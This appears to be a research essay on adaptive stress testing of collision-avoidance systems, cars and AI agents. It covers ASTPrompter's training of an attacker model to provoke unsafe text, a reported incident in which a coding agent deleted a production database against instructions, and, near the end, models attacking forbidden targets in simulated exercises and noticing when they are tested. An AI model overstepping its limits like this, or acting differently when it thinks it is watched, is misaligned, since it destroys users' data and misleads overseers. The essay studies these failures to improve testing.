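The software under test was a prototype of ACAS X, which the FAA was developing to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large transport aircraft in the United States must carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb, descend or hold, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The failure event was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

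In the two-aircraft tests, the starting positions and speeds came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's statistical model of the national airspace, built from a large body of radar data. Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision. Only the pilots' own maneuvers were random. The radar had no errors, and every pilot obeyed the first instruction after exactly five seconds and later ones after three. The search could therefore vary how the pilots flew before an instruction took effect, but it could not make a sensor fail or a pilot ignore a warning.

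Tree search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 iterations for each. In a separate comparison, also on two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues ran tree search and plain random sampling for the same amount of time on the same laptop. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time limit increased, while random sampling found none at any limit.

The search picked the pilots' maneuvers to cause near-collisions, so the 18% is not an accident rate. The same publication reports a simulation of almost 6 million encounters drawn from the Lincoln Laboratory model, in which a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, roughly a thousandth of the AST figure. ACAS X was also not necessarily safe in the other 82 encounters. The search always returns its highest-scoring path, and when that path contains no near-collision,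 there may be none to find or the algorithm may have missed it.

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so an instruction to climb that was sensible when ACAS X gave it sent the lower aircraft up toward the other. Some involved a sharp turn combined with a fast descent. In others, a pilot maneuvered hard in the wrong direction before starting to comply, although ACAS X handled most cases of that kind. Most failures had more than one cause.

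The developers of ACAS X judged many of the failure scenarios that adaptive stress testing found to be very rare in real operations. One group was even rarer than the model implied. In these scenarios, two aircraft are about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerates toward the other. Real pilots receive a traffic alert well before ACAS X gives its first instruction, which makes such a blunder less likely, but the developers knew that the simulator left out this effect. The failure that is most likely according to the model may therefore not be the most likely in real flight. The developers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier, but it would then have raised more alarms in ordinary flight. Whether earlier intervention is worth the extra alarms depends on how often the blunder really happens.

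In the more artificial three-aircraft tests, the aircraft started evenly spaced on a circle and flew toward its center, on course to meet after about 40 seconds. With 1,000 iterations per encounter, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In one of these, an aircraft was caught between one below it and another closing in from above, and Lee and colleagues were unsure whether any instruction could have helped.

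ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages to assign one to climb and the other to descend. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from two others, it normally stays level while they go around it. In the encounters that AST found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. They all got the same instruction and gained no vertical separation as they closed in. The ACAS X developers told Lee and colleagues that they already knew about this fault, and that both the ACAS X and the TCAS teams were working on it.

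AST found a fault that the engineers independently considered real and worth fixing, and it did so without any knowledge of the coordination rules. This is good evidence for the method, of a kind that steered tests of AI agents seldom have. However, it is only one case, and the engineers already knew about the fault.

### Failures in one system but not the other

An engineer deciding whether to replace TCAS with ACAS X needs to know where ACAS X does worse. Lee and colleagues therefore extended the method to differential adaptive stress testing. It runs two copies of the simulator, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and gives both the same seeds, so the pilots make the same random maneuvers in both copies until the two systems give different instructions.

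The reward is highest when ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. It includes a bonus for a near-collision in the ACAS X simulation and a penalty of the same size for one in the TCAS simulation. It also increases when the aircraft come closer together in the ACAS X simulation or stay farther apart in the TCAS simulation. Each step adds the log likelihoods from both simulators.

*Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, describes a search of 2,700 two-aircraft encounters that returned the 10 highest-scoring paths for each, 27,000 in all. 28 of these paths contained a near-collision under ACAS X. When Lee and colleagues swapped ACAS X and TCAS, 39 of 27,000 paths contained one under TCAS. The ACAS X search took three hours per encounter on one processor, or 8,100 processor-hours in total.

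Lee and colleagues describe 39 failure paths for TCAS against 28 for ACAS X as 39% more failures, and find it reassuring that ordinary simulation also favors ACAS X. The path counts exaggerate the evidence, because several of the 10 paths from one encounter can be versions of the same failure. The 39 TCAS paths came from 22 starting positions, and the 28 ACAS X paths came from only 10. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, and the starting positions were independent, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur about 1 time in 20. The ordinary simulations, one of them with 75 million encounters, are much stronger evidence about which system is safer overall. In those simulations, ACAS X reduced near-collisions by between 17% and 54%, depending on the set of encounters.

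The differential search is more useful for showing why the systems differ. In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. TCAS gave no instruction and they passed safely. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. ACAS X then strengthened its instruction in the original direction, which was now the wrong one. In other encounters, TCAS avoided a near-collision by warning earlier. ACAS X waits longer before it alerts, which spares pilots many unnecessary alarms but also causes failures like these.

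The search also showed characteristic weaknesses in TCAS. In one case, TCAS issued its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed them. Because the pilots responded with a delay, each correction took effect after the aircraft had changed places. The aircraft crossed three times and nearly collided on the third. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not reverse them.

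Lee and colleagues report that all 28 ACAS X failures were operationally rare, and they could not explain how the aircraft in one of them would have reached their starting positions. The reward in these tests included an extra penalty for pilots who accelerate hard against an instruction, because the ACAS X team already knew about that failure and wanted to see others. The tests contributed to the safety case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

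### Why 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ is not a probability

Lee and colleagues report a probability density for each of their example encounters. For the first, in which the aircraft cross in altitude during a pilot's delay, it is 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Because this is a density rather than a probability, its small value doesn't mean that the encounter is too unlikely to worry about.

Each of the database faults either happens or doesn't, so it has a probability. A turn rate or climb rate can take any value in a range, so the probability of one exact value is zero. A continuous model instead gives each value a density, which is probability per unit of the variable, so its size depends on the units chosen.

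The probability density of a path depends on the units of measurement. If a pilot's change in vertical speed at each step is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10 feet per second, the density at each step is 1/20. In feet per minute, the range is −600 to +600 and the density is 1/1,200. Over 40 steps, the same flight has a density of about 10⁻⁵² in feet per second and about 10⁻¹²³ in feet per minute. In thousands of feet per second, the density would be 50 at each step and far above 1 for the whole path, so it cannot be a probability.

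Multiplying over many steps also makes the density tiny for ordinary flights. In this example, every possible flight, even the most uneventful, has a density of 10⁻⁵². A tiny density is meaningful only when compared with the densities of other paths, so Lee and colleagues call theirs an unnormalized measure of likelihood.

The densities of two paths can be compared if the paths have the same random variables and the same number of steps, because the units then cancel. Otherwise, the comparison is less reliable. A second encounter has a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, about 12 times that of the first, but it lasted 48 seconds and the first lasted 36. The two products therefore have different numbers of terms, and a change of units could reverse their order. The coordination fault has a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, about 100 billion times that of the first encounter, but it involves three aircraft and a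 different starting model, so this ratio does not measure their relative likelihood.

The same problem can occur within a single search. A near-collision ends the run, so failing paths differ in length, and their ranking may partly reflect how early the near-collision happened.

The search does not calculate a real probability. To get one, an analyst would have to define a range of similar flights and integrate the density over all of them. The analyst would also need the probability of the starting position, because the AST objective is conditional on that position.

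Discrete events avoid the problem of units, but the probability of each path still depends on how finely the tester divides the events. If the tester in the database case splits "the last backup failed" into 10 equally likely causes, every path to permanent loss becomes 10 times less likely, while the chance of losing the invoices stays the same.

### Cars at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to self-driving cars. A simulated car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while one or two pedestrians cross. The search controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. Any collision counts as a failure. The driving software is deliberately simple and not very safe, since it ignores pedestrians until they have stepped into the road.

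The study compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbances to choose. The network takes in the simulation's state and outputs an average value for each disturbance, and the algorithm samples around those averages. After each batch of runs, the algorithm adjusts the network to make high-reward choices more likely. Tree search records individual sequences, whereas the network learns a general rule that it can apply to similar situations.

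A higher score in the table, meaning one closer to zero, indicates less unusual behavior on the way to the collision.

| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Score, tree search | Score, deep learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pedestrian, starting close to the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 2 meters farther back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
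| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Deep learning found a more likely collision than tree search in all three scenarios. Much of the difference comes from how tree search uses seeds. One seed sets the pedestrian's movement and all the sensor errors at once, so tree search could not find a good movement while keeping the errors at zero, and small errors added up over the run. When Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree-search scores without sensor errors, they improved to −71, −15 and −104, which were still worse than deep learning's. In the two-pedestrian scenario, a single seed also set both pedestrians' movements, and the one who was never hit moved more than necessary.

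The advantage in speed is less certain. Koren and colleagues write that deep learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did, but by their figures it needed 43% in the second scenario. They also multiplied the average for a single tree-search run by 100 to represent the effort needed to be confident in the result, and describe no such adjustment for deep learning. Without the multiplication, deep learning needed about a sixth as many steps in the first scenario and a sixteenth in the third, but 43 times as many in the second. In the second scenario, the pedestrian walks into the car's path almost without prompting, so a few random tries are enough to find a collision.

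The path with the best score is not always the most likely one, even under the model of pedestrians that Koren and colleagues used, because the scores are not log likelihoods. They measured how far each disturbance lay from the average one using the Mahalanobis distance, M, a multivariate version of standard deviations, and applied a penalty of log(1 + M) at each step. This penalty grows much more slowly than it would under the normal distribution they assumed for the pedestrians. One extreme lurch with M = 6 gets a penalty of 1.9, and three mild deviations with M = 1 get a total penalty of 2.1, so the lurch scores better. Under the normal distribution, the path with three mild deviations has a density about 15 million times higher.

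Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in the first and third scenarios and the car for the collision in the second. Only that collision suggested an improvement, which was to make the car watch for people approaching the curb.

Unlike the original method, the first network had to read the simulator's internal state. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed this requirement by using a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of its own earlier choices. They also trained a single network on a range of starting positions and speeds, which they divided into 32 regions for the comparison. Tree search, run from the center of each region, found collisions in 21. The new network found collisions in all 32 when it could try many starting points per region. When it had to start from the centers, it found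 collisions in only 25, compared with 29 for the older type of network. Its collisions from the centers were less unusual than those found by tree search, with a best score of −98.9 compared with −145.8.

Lipkis, Lee and colleagues later returned to aviation in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, using deep learning to test the version of ACAS X for small drones. They found that deep learning significantly improved on tree search. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) proposes using AST to find rare, dangerous conditions in autonomous spacecraft.

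In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) build on the objective and the three-part reward to test collision avoidance on ships. They again use a recurrent network because parts of the simulator are hidden. They report that in earlier ship tests, the search adjusted the other vessel's acceleration at short fixed intervals, which could produce jerky, unrealistic courses, such as a ship that keeps steering straight at its target. An intermediate version let the search choose only waypoints, and each had to bring the vessel nearer to its destination. The courses became more realistic, but the search found only near-collisions. The 2026 version adds more vessels under the search's control and a reward that discourages abrupt turns.

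## What can stand in for likelihood when the environment is written by a language model?

Adaptive stress testing needs a model of likelihood, which in aviation came from measurements. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), researchers took nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, extracted the encounters between aircraft, and fitted a probabilistic model to them. Even in aviation, data may run short when new types of aircraft enter the airspace.

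Nobody has a comparable model of what an AI agent deals with, such as emails, file systems and colleagues. A tester would need to know how often a backup fails or a colleague replies too late, given what has happened so far in the run. A tempting shortcut is to replace p(x | s) in the AST objective with the probability that the emulator's language model assigns to each tool result it writes. Two research groups have applied AST to language models. One used a version of this shortcut, and the other left likelihood out.

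### Rewarding likely text

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains one language model, the attacker, to provoke another, the defender, into writing unsafe text. Each run starts with a harmless passage from Reddit. The attacker continues the passage, the defender continues from there, and they repeat this for three turns. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 then estimates the probability that the text is unsafe.

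To keep the attacks likely, Hardy and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 40, the perplexity would be 40. More predictable text has a lower perplexity. The reward for an attacker's text a, following the context s, is

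R = α × (unsafety of the defender's text) + ζ × (unsafety of both texts together) + γ × log p(a | s) / (length of a)

The ζ term covers cases where two halves look harmless separately but are unsafe together. The γ term is −γ times the log perplexity, calculated from the defender's probabilities, and it replaces the log likelihood in AST. At each turn during training, the attacker writes two continuations, the defender responds to both, and the attacker learns to prefer the continuation with the higher reward.

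The table shows the results against Llama-3.1 8B, with the average log perplexities converted to ordinary perplexities.

| Source of the attack text | Perplexity | Defender's text rated unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B with no extra training | 21 | 2.6% |
| The same model trained on toxic prompts | 34 | 7.4% |
| ASTPrompter | 39 | 39.0% |
| Attacks written by people | 72 | 3.0% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 83 | 5.7% |

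Hardy and colleagues summarize this as a success rate 5.1 times higher, with text 2.1 times more likely. The two figures seem to come from different comparisons. The model trained on toxic prompts came closest to ASTPrompter's success rate, and its text was slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's. The 2.1 matches the ratio of AdvPrompter's perplexity to ASTPrompter's.

Perplexity is also measured per token, so a ratio of 2.1 between two texts of 20 tokens each makes one about 3 million times more likely than the other. The same arithmetic makes ASTPrompter's text look less ordinary. Its perplexity of 39, against 21 for normal text from the model, is a factor of 1.8 per token, or more than 100,000 over 20 tokens, although Hardy and colleagues write that their attack causes almost no change in perplexity.

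Hardy and colleagues varied γ between 0 and 1 to trace a curve of success against perplexity. Attackers trained with a low γ succeeded more often but wrote less likely text. Within the output of any one method, however, the more likely texts tended to succeed more often. The curve is perhaps the most useful idea here for people who test agents, because it shows how much success they give up for each gain in plausibility. Each success rate reported for the steered emulators described earlier is a single point on such a curve, and nobody has plotted the full curves.

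The experiment was very different from a test of agents. The defenders were four base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They had no tools, and a classifier identified failures from passages of text. The attacks transferred between models. An attacker built from Mistral 7B achieved average unsafety scores of 0.66 to 0.76 against the four defenders.

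The defender's own probabilities also suit this task better than they would suit testing an agent. A base model left to continue a Reddit thread could write the attacker's text by itself, so its probability for that text measures how likely it is to reach the failure on its own. An agent's tool results come from a database or a mail server, and the probabilities the agent assigns don't affect whether last night's backup worked. Even real text can have low probability under the model. The defender assigned far lower probability to the attacks written by people than to its own output. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) also scores prompts by the target model's probabilities, but presents this as a way to keep them fluent, a more modest aim.

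### Stress testing language-model planners

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to agents because it studies language models that choose actions. In the main task, a model drives a simulated car on a highway. It reads a description of nearby traffic and chooses whether to change lanes, accelerate, slow down or carry on.

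The search freezes the simulation at one moment and changes only what the model reads. It has nine possible changes:

- set a conservative or an aggressive driving style (two changes)
- remove the positions, speeds, accelerations or lane details (four changes)
- remove the worked examples from the prompt
- add noise to the measurements
- shuffle the order of the details.

These combine into 240 different prompts, each with one driving style and at least one kind of measurement left in. Asking for five answers to each prompt at 20 moments would take 24,000 model calls, so Chakraborty and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search to explore only some of the prompts.

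Chakraborty and colleagues tried three definitions of a bad outcome. Two measure how much the five answers disagree, as a sign that the model is uncertain. The third is the negative of the driving simulator's average reward for the chosen actions, where the simulator rewards fast driving without collisions. After each step, the search is rewarded for the change in badness. Over a whole path these changes add up to the badness of the final prompt, so removing three sensors scores the same as removing one if the two paths end equally badly. This is closer to falsification than to most-likely failure analysis. They acknowledge that the search's reward treats the loss of every sensor alike, and suggest adding a penalty for removing sensors that seldom fail.

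An engineer could measure how often a speed sensor drops out, but a shuffled list or an aggressive system prompt has no such rate because it depends on how a developer writes the prompt. For these changes, listing the ones that alter the model's decisions may be more useful than ranking them by likelihood.

The weaker models were very sensitive to the changes. Llama 3.2 3B gave at least three different actions in its five answers for about 60% of the prompts the search visited, compared with about half for Dolphin 3.0 8B and roughly a quarter for Qwen 3 8B. In one scene where another car was merging close by, removing positions or speeds tended to make Qwen less consistent, while adding noise made it more consistent. Over ten full drives, the search's findings helped produce prompts that made Qwen crash, though not reliably. In smaller trials, Qwen steered a robot through a crowd and landed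 a simulated spacecraft. Some changes made the robot head away from its goal or exceed its speed limit, and hiding the spacecraft's position consistently led to poor landing decisions.

The benefit of the tree search is less clear. Across the three models, about 45% of prompts produced three or more different actions, both when the search covered the whole space and when it tested only about 60 prompts. Chakraborty and colleagues take this as evidence that a partial search is efficient. But 60 prompts picked at random should give about the same percentage, so the figure doesn't show that the search favored prompts that cause trouble.

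### Why the probability of a text is not the probability of an event

Suppose a tester used the emulator's text probabilities to rank outcomes in the database cleanup. The agent tries to restore the deleted invoices, and the emulator could return either of two tool results:

- "Restore aborted: checksum mismatch in snapshot 9f3ac07be214"
- "Restore failed because fires have destroyed all three data centers."

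The checksum message describes a damaged backup, which is an ordinary fault, while the fire message describes something that almost never happens. Even a language model that assigned the correct probability to both events would rank the messages in the wrong order, because the probability of a text is the probability of the event multiplied by the probability of that exact wording, given the event. The figures below are invented except the one for the identifier, which follows from 12 random characters with 16 possible values each.

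| | Checksum message | Fire message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the event | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Probability of the words, given the event | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Probability of the identifier | 1 in 16¹² | (none) |
| Probability of the whole text | 7 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fire message is 14 million times more likely as text, although the fires are 20 million times less likely as an event. The random identifier alone causes this reversal, and real tool results are full of identifiers, timestamps and record numbers.

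Perplexity averages over tokens, so the ranking depends on how the model splits the text. The fire message has about 11 tokens and a perplexity of 23. If the identifier is 6 tokens long, the checksum message has a perplexity of 51 and looks less plausible than the fire message. If the identifier is 12 tokens long, the perplexity drops to 15 and the checksum message looks more plausible.

Padding also distorts perplexity. Suppose the emulator adds "Please contact your system administrator if the problem persists." to the fire message, and each of the 10 new tokens has a probability of 0.9. The perplexity falls from 23 to about 5 and the probability of the whole text falls by about two-thirds, although the fires are as likely as before. An emulator trained to keep its perplexity low could therefore learn to add boilerplate to its descriptions of absurd events.

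Researchers met a version of this problem when they used text probabilities to score multiple-choice answers. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) notes that many strings can express the same idea, so any one string has only part of the idea's probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the gap as the total probability of all the synonyms of an answer minus the probability of the one wording the test counts. Adding up the probabilities of every way to report a damaged backup would recover the 1 in 50, but the identifier alone can take 16¹² values. A tester could avoid the sum by having the emulator choose an event from a short list before it writes anything, and scoring only that choice.

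This would remove the effect of wording, but the model would still have to estimate accurately how likely the events are, and the evidence that models can do this is mixed. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared the probabilities that base models give to pairs of sentences differing in one word. The models usually gave typical events a higher probability than impossible ones. But when the possible event was unusual and the impossible one used a word related to the topic, every model performed at or below chance. For example, models tended to give a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket "by the brake" than "by the explorer". In a family of models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither size nor further training raised performance on these pairs above chance.

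Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, found more agreement between the probability of text and the likelihood of the events it describes. They wrote 70 everyday openings with endings in categories that ranged from probable to inconceivable, such as chilling a drink using ice, snow, fire or yesterday. The probabilities from GPT-2 and Llama 3 models clearly separated the categories and predicted people's ratings of how likely the events were.

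The two results are compatible. Text probability carries some information about events, particularly when texts share an opening and differ by a word or two. It becomes unreliable when an impossible event fits the topic, and Michaelov and colleagues chose their hardest sentences to show this. Neither group tested tool results, but a steered emulator is likely to write impossible events that fit the topic. For example, it might report that a harmless count of duplicates corrupted the invoices, which is impossible but worded like any other report about a database. A tester might use low text probability to discard gibberish, but text probability is a poor way to rank two believable reports of rare faults.

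### Faults with rates set by a program

A more direct approach is to write the disturbances as code and give each a rate. The probability of any sequence then follows from the program, and AST can use it unchanged. The weak point is the source of the rates. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) sets them by hand, with light, medium and heavy profiles in which between 5% and 30% of tool calls fail. This allows a fair comparison between agents, but which failure is most likely under a profile depends on the rates its designers chose.

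Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their mix of faults on bug reports. Their program sits between an agent and tools that it connects to through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The program can corrupt a result slightly or badly, return it in the wrong format, replace it with an error, delay it, or never deliver it. To set the frequency of each fault, they had a language model classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public software projects. Of the faults they kept, 71% were explicit errors and 91% were permanent, meaning they recur until somebody fixes them.

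These faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than one with 20 billion. But Iannillo and colleagues state that the mix of faults reflects how often people report each one relative to the others, not how often tools fail in operation. People tend to report bugs that persist and that others can reproduce, so brief glitches are probably underrepresented.

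Relative frequencies of faults can still show which of some failure paths is more likely. Suppose one path needs a single tool that never replies, which accounts for 8% of reported faults, and another needs two separate explicit errors, which account for 71%. Suppose also that faults occur independently and that an unknown share q of calls go wrong. In runs with the same number of calls, the path with two errors is more likely only if 0.71² × q² is greater than 0.08 × q × (1 − q), which requires q to be above about 14%. A tester who is confident that q is lower than that can rank the path with the unresponsive tool as more likely without knowing q exactly. When two paths contain the same number of faults, q cancels out.

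A catalogue of tool faults also leaves out much of what matters in the database case. It doesn't cover a cascading delete, which is not a fault because the owner configured the database to do it, or a colleague who fails to notice missing invoices for a month.

### Rates from incident reports

Incident records cover events like these. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. In one, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025 after being told repeatedly not to make changes. In 92 of the records, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those involved real harm.

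These counts are not reliable estimates of probability. More than half of the records (285) are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only 5 of these involved real harm. The mix of records therefore depends heavily on what security researchers publish. Among the records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm, or 40% if the ten largest sources are left out. Kumar and colleagues rule out using the registry to estimate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agent runs produced the incidents. They note that NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation has the same limitation. Aviation can get the missing denominator from radar, while the equivalent for agents would be logs of ordinary runs, most of which are held by private companies.

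Underreporting adds to the uncertainty. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes it as systemic. The paper also notes that the OECD's monitor can split one incident into several entries when news coverage continues for months. Even so, it treats a database that overcounts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

Suppose a registry listed five cases in which an agent's delete operation permanently destroyed records. If agents had run between 1 million and 1 billion deletes, and between 1% and 50% of such losses became public, the true rate could be from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 2,000. That range is too wide to rank most pairs of failures by likelihood. Incident records are better suited to deciding which disturbances to include in the simulator.

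### Asking for the odds, or sampling them

When no records exist, a tester can ask an expert or a language model how likely an event is, but very small probabilities are hard to state. When Hu and colleagues asked people to rate events from 0 to 100, the ratings for impossible and inconceivable events were both close to zero and not statistically different. Such a scale is too coarse to distinguish 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 10 million.

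*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models' stated confidence in their answers mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. That work didn't cover the odds of external events, but the same rounding would reduce a rare fault's probability to zero. Using words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions of likelihood, and that neither using larger models nor asking for an explanation reliably corrected this.

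Breaking the event into parts should make its probability easier to estimate. Few people could judge directly whether permanent loss of the invoices has a probability of 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000, but a database administrator could sensibly estimate how often deletes cascade, how often backups fail, and how often nobody notices in time. The administrator would also need to say whether these events tend to occur together, as the delete and the lost backups reportedly did at PocketOS.

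Repeated sampling seems to avoid the need for stated odds. The tester runs a faithful emulator many times from the same point and counts how often each result appears. If somebody sorts the results into events, the counts measure how often each event occurs rather than each wording. The method is practical if the tester samples one step at a time instead of whole rollouts, because a few hundred samples give a rough estimate of how often a 1-in-20 cascade occurs.

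The frequencies may not reflect even the model's own probability estimates. Zhao and colleagues found that language models often fail to reproduce probabilities they are given. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. The models chose one server so rarely that an attacker who knew this would succeed at least 96% of the time, compared with 75% against a truly random choice.

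Changing the sampling settings did not fix such biases, and the later stages of training may make them worse. When asked for a random digit, the base version of Qwen3-8B gave no digit a probability above 14%, while the finished model gave one digit 66%. An emulator built on a finished model could return the same fault repeatedly only because the model gives that fault a high probability.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that models could recognize a coin's bias from a set of flips much better than they could produce flips with that bias. This suggests that a tester should ask the model to judge probabilities, then use ordinary software to sample from them. Gu and colleagues likewise found that leading models can convert supplied random numbers into samples from a simple target distribution.

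But better sampling cannot supply facts the emulator lacks. In *SynthTools* (2025), a simulator's tool results were 94% accurate, but when a tool's description did not cover a case, the simulator had to invent the behavior. *MCP-Persona* (2026) reports that a simulator working only from documentation produced generic error messages in place of the real server's specific codes. Thousands of samples from such a simulator would give a precise estimate of how often it invents something, but would not show how the real tool behaves.

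Until someone collects usage logs on the scale of the radar data, a tester will probably have to combine these sources. Incident records can suggest which events to include, people who run the systems can estimate a range for each probability, and a program can draw the events while the language model only writes the text. Rough ranges are often enough to rank failures. In the database case, the cascade with a failed backup is 2,000 times as likely as the hardware breakdown. If the estimates for the cascade, the backup failure and the unnoticed loss were each ten times too high, that combination would still be twice as likely as the breakdown.

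## When does a simulated failure say nothing about the agent?

A failure can be fairly likely and still reveal little about the agent. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) calls a software failure spurious if it results from an invalid or unrealistic input. For AI agents, the term must also cover cases where the harm was unavoidable, the judge misread the run, or the agent acted differently because it noticed the test.

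### Results that a real tool would not return

In the database cleanup, suppose the agent deletes 40 duplicate customers and the emulator confirms the deletion. Ten calls later, the agent lists the customers again, and the emulator still shows all 40 duplicates. The agent repeats the delete, and the emulator now reports that the original records and their invoices are gone. A real database would have shown no duplicates after the first delete, so this loss comes from the emulator's inconsistent output.

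Liu and colleagues call this kind of forgetting state drift. The models in EnvSimBench received the current state with every call, so they had nothing to remember, but they still made more errors as the number of changes grew. They predicted the new state correctly 36% to 72% of the time when there was one change to make, and no model exceeded 4% when there were five. With more than four changes, many models predicted no change. In a long rollout, the emulator usually has to infer the state from the conversation, so contradictions are probably more common.

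Some strange results are realistic, however. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists out-of-date results among the faults that future tests should simulate, and cites a public bug report of one. If the company reads its customer list from a copy that lags a minute behind, deleted records can reappear, and an agent that deletes twice has a real weakness. The failure counts against the agent if the real tool could have returned the same result. Repeating the run on a staging version of the real application, which *ForesightSafety-SAGE* proposes for selected scenarios, would often show whether it could.

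Other results are possible but far too improbable to count against the agent. Suppose the agent confirms that the backup is sound, exports the invoices and then deletes the duplicates, and the emulator reports that the backup and the export both became corrupted within the same minute. This could happen, but it gives no reason to prefer a different agent. Searches for car crashes have the same problem. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2024) warns that a search that rewards only danger can produce counter-intuitive crashes, such as head-on collisions, and misleading safety reports.

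### When the judge misreads the run

Suppose the agent runs a deletion in preview mode, which only lists what it would remove, and then reports "40 duplicates found for removal". A judge that skims the transcript could record a permanent loss even though nothing was deleted.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how often a judge raises false alarms of this kind. He took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that was given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults. Since the judge was reading the same text as in the clean runs, those percentages are its false alarm rate. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

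False alarms can make up a large share of reported failures. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 flagged as unsafe 287 responses from agents with memory, but a human annotator considered 112 of them safe. The judge missed only 2 unsafe responses.

Other judges miss real failures. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge that read the full transcripts missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that rule-based checks caught. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), human annotators rated 72% of a sample of GPT-4o runs unsafe, while GPT-4.1 rated only 36% unsafe, partly because it took tool errors as a sign that the agent had never reached the dangerous part of the task, even when it had. Testers therefore can't correct for judges by discounting every failure rate by the same amount.

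Checking facts works better than labelling behavior. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that two judges agreed only moderately when they labelled agents' behavior (κ = 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but agreed much more when they compared the agents' answers with known correct answers (κ = 0.91). In the database case, a program could count the invoices at the end, as long as the simulated database exists outside the emulator's text.

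### When the agent notices the test

An agent might notice that all the invoices have the same date and conclude that the database is fake. It could then skip the backup check because nothing seems to be at stake, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. It could also decide that someone is grading its caution and look too safe by refusing a delete that it would have carried out in real use.

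In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured simulation awareness, where a model recognizes that its surroundings are simulated, separately from evaluation awareness, where it recognizes a test of its alignment. They put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises in which attacking an uninvolved outsider was off limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted such an attack in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. But in 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with under 10% for Mythos 5. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is therefore much weaker evidence of what it would do in deployment.

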